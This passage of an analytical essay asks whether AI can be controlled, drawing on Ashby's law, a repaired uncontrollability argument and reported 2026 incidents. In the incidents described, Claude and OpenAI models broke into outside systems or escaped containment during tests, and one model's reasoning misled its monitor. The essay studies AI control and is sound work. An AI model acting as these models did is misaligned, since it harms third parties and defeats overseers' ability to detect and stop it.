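The limit prevents satisfactory control only if fewer than four outcomes are acceptable. An owner who wants the hand somewhere from 12 to 3 gets this every time, although the controller has a quarter as many responses as there are disturbances. If only 12 and 1 are acceptable, the controller fails for half of the disturbances. Having four or more acceptable outcomes does not guarantee success. If all six even hours are acceptable, the controller still fails whenever the hand starts at an odd hour, because turning it back by 4 or 8 leaves it at an odd hour. An author applying the law to AI would therefore have to identify the acceptable outcomes as well as compare the AI's variety with its controllers' variety.

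Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the law has been proved for a controller with perfect information and infinite speed. Slower or less informed controllers do worse, so these assumptions are no reason to dismiss the law. For example, a controller that learns only whether the hand is between 12 and 5 or between 6 and 11 cannot reduce the number of outcomes below eight.

The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes is more questionable, because barriers are designed to make it false. If a computer has no network connection, an AI running on it can try to contact a thousand different websites, and every attempt has the same outcome. The controller needs only one response, which it can choose in advance.

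A sceptic can reply that a highly capable AI will find a disturbance the barrier does not cover, such as persuading an employee to connect the cable. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how AI systems and employees will behave, and counting disturbances and responses does not establish it.

A related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby is often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem concerns optimal control, not sufficient control. It states that the simplest optimal regulators must behave as an image of the system. It therefore doesn't show that people cannot regulate an AI they cannot model. The thermostat that protected the orchids was good enough without a model of the weather. Even an optimal regulator's model can be crude. The clock's controller only has to track which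 third of the dial the hand is in.

### A repaired argument

Once nothing depends on Kalman's property or on a demand for perfection, an argument for uncontrollable AI could run as follows:

1. Some specified outcomes are so bad that people need to prevent them.
2. An AI can behave in a way that leads to one of these outcomes, and no safeguard compatible with using the AI would let people block this behaviour, or notice it in time to stop it.
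3. In the conditions in which people will use the AI, there is a real chance that it will behave in this way.
4. Therefore people who use the AI run a real risk of a very bad outcome that they cannot prevent.

The argument is valid, and it avoids equivocation by not using the word "control". Its second line alone rules out preventive control. The third gives people a reason to care, since the heater that could not save the orchids from a long spell at −15 °C is good enough in a town where such a spell never occurs.

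Which outcomes count as bad depends partly on values. A company may care most about leaks of its data, and a government about attacks on power stations. The choice also affects the rest of the argument, because people may be able to block one outcome but not the other.

Whether people can block the behaviour is partly a mathematical question. Given a list of states and events, Ramadge and Wonham's condition determines which rules a supervisor can enforce. But an engineer has to inspect the equipment to find out whether all messages pass through the gate, and someone has to measure how long the staff take to notice an alarm. Possible defences outside the AI also matter. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a harbour authority can prevent floods without controlling the tide.

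The chance that the behaviour will occur is an empirical question, because no general theorem about control supplies the numbers it depends on. If an AI attempts something dangerous in one task out of 100,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, and people give the AI a billion tasks a year, they should expect ten successful attempts a year. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in a hundred years if the two monitors made their mistakes independently. If both missed exactly the same attempts, the second monitor would make no difference.

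### What the incidents of 2026 add

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence on all of these questions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

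Breaking into strangers' systems clearly should be prevented, but the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of this episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer specification would probably have helped there. It might have helped less in the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change that model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

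The incidents also show that people can fail to notice such behaviour in time. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 records afterwards, and found the fourth, from January, only in August. But the models were running, as is standard in such tests, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if it had isolated the environments as intended.

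Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the behaviour. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught it reliably. The cyber classifiers on one released model would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that its environment was a simulation misled the monitor too. When the same reasoning misleads both a model and its monitor, the monitor is most likely to fail when the model goes wrong, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimates the risk.

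Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the simulation to reproduce the conditions of the incident. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. A wider search of some 481 million records found no further incident of similar or greater severity. However, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so a reassuring test result is not conclusive.

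OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is mainly relevant to whether people can block dangerous behaviour or notice it in time. It describes layered defences, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the plan, adds that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online. For research jobs, a separate mechanism stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

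Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on two other times. People can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to give the order + 35 seconds < time until the harm

The runs in Anthropic's incidents took many hours, so 35 seconds is negligible by comparison, and the difficulty was noticing the problem. If a model can send a stolen password to an outside computer in a second, stopping it after 35 seconds is too late, and only a barrier already in place can help. Stopping the output also doesn't undo what the model has done elsewhere.

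OpenAI's experience shows why it uses several layers. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models went beyond their intended boundaries during internal security tests, despite the controls in place. As in Anthropic's case, the models were running with reduced safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in a separate escape that September. A promised stopping time is therefore evidence of preventive control only if the stop mechanism works when needed.

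### From "did not" to "cannot"

These incidents show that people did not prevent certain bad outcomes with the safeguards they had. The repaired argument needs the stronger claim that no workable safeguard would have prevented them. People who think AI is controllable can fairly point out that Anthropic has identified safeguards that would have stopped the incidents it studied in depth, and that several of its results have improved. Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, has generally decreased across Anthropic's production models, and more alignment training reduced it further in a test.

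Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design and every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. But he thinks it more likely that a solution exists and nobody will find it in time. If he is right, the danger could be great even though the claim of impossibility is false.

Sceptics can answer that today's models are the wrong test. Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, just as cryptographers assume the most capable attacker. He reports the view that people may have several attempts at easier versions of the control problem but only one at the worst case. Learning from incidents, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing, works only if people survive the incidents and can still correct the system afterwards. Anthropic has said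 that improving its monitoring gets harder as models advance. One possible reason is that a monitor may accept a model's false argument, as one already has.

The sceptics' answer makes the second line of the repaired argument more plausible for future AI but does not prove it. Their answer holds only if the ability to evade safeguards grows faster than the safeguards improve, and people keep using such systems anyway. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less in the simulation than Mythos 5 did, but 30 per cent is still a high rate, and nobody knows how well these results apply to more capable systems.

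The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Yampolskiy complains that researchers have invested in the control problem without first showing it is solvable, which he says is the wrong order in computer science. Yudkowsky puts the burden on anyone who declares it unsolvable. Both demands can be reasonable, because they concern different decisions. Someone who wants to abandon research on control needs strong reasons to think it cannot succeed, while someone who wants to switch on a dangerous system needs strong reasons to think its safeguards will work, not just a lack of proof that they will fail.

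Other industries require the second kind of reasons in the form of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. A developer who cannot make the case has a reason to leave the AI off, but has not shown that it is uncontrollable. Leaving it off protects people only if everyone else who could switch on a similar system does the same.
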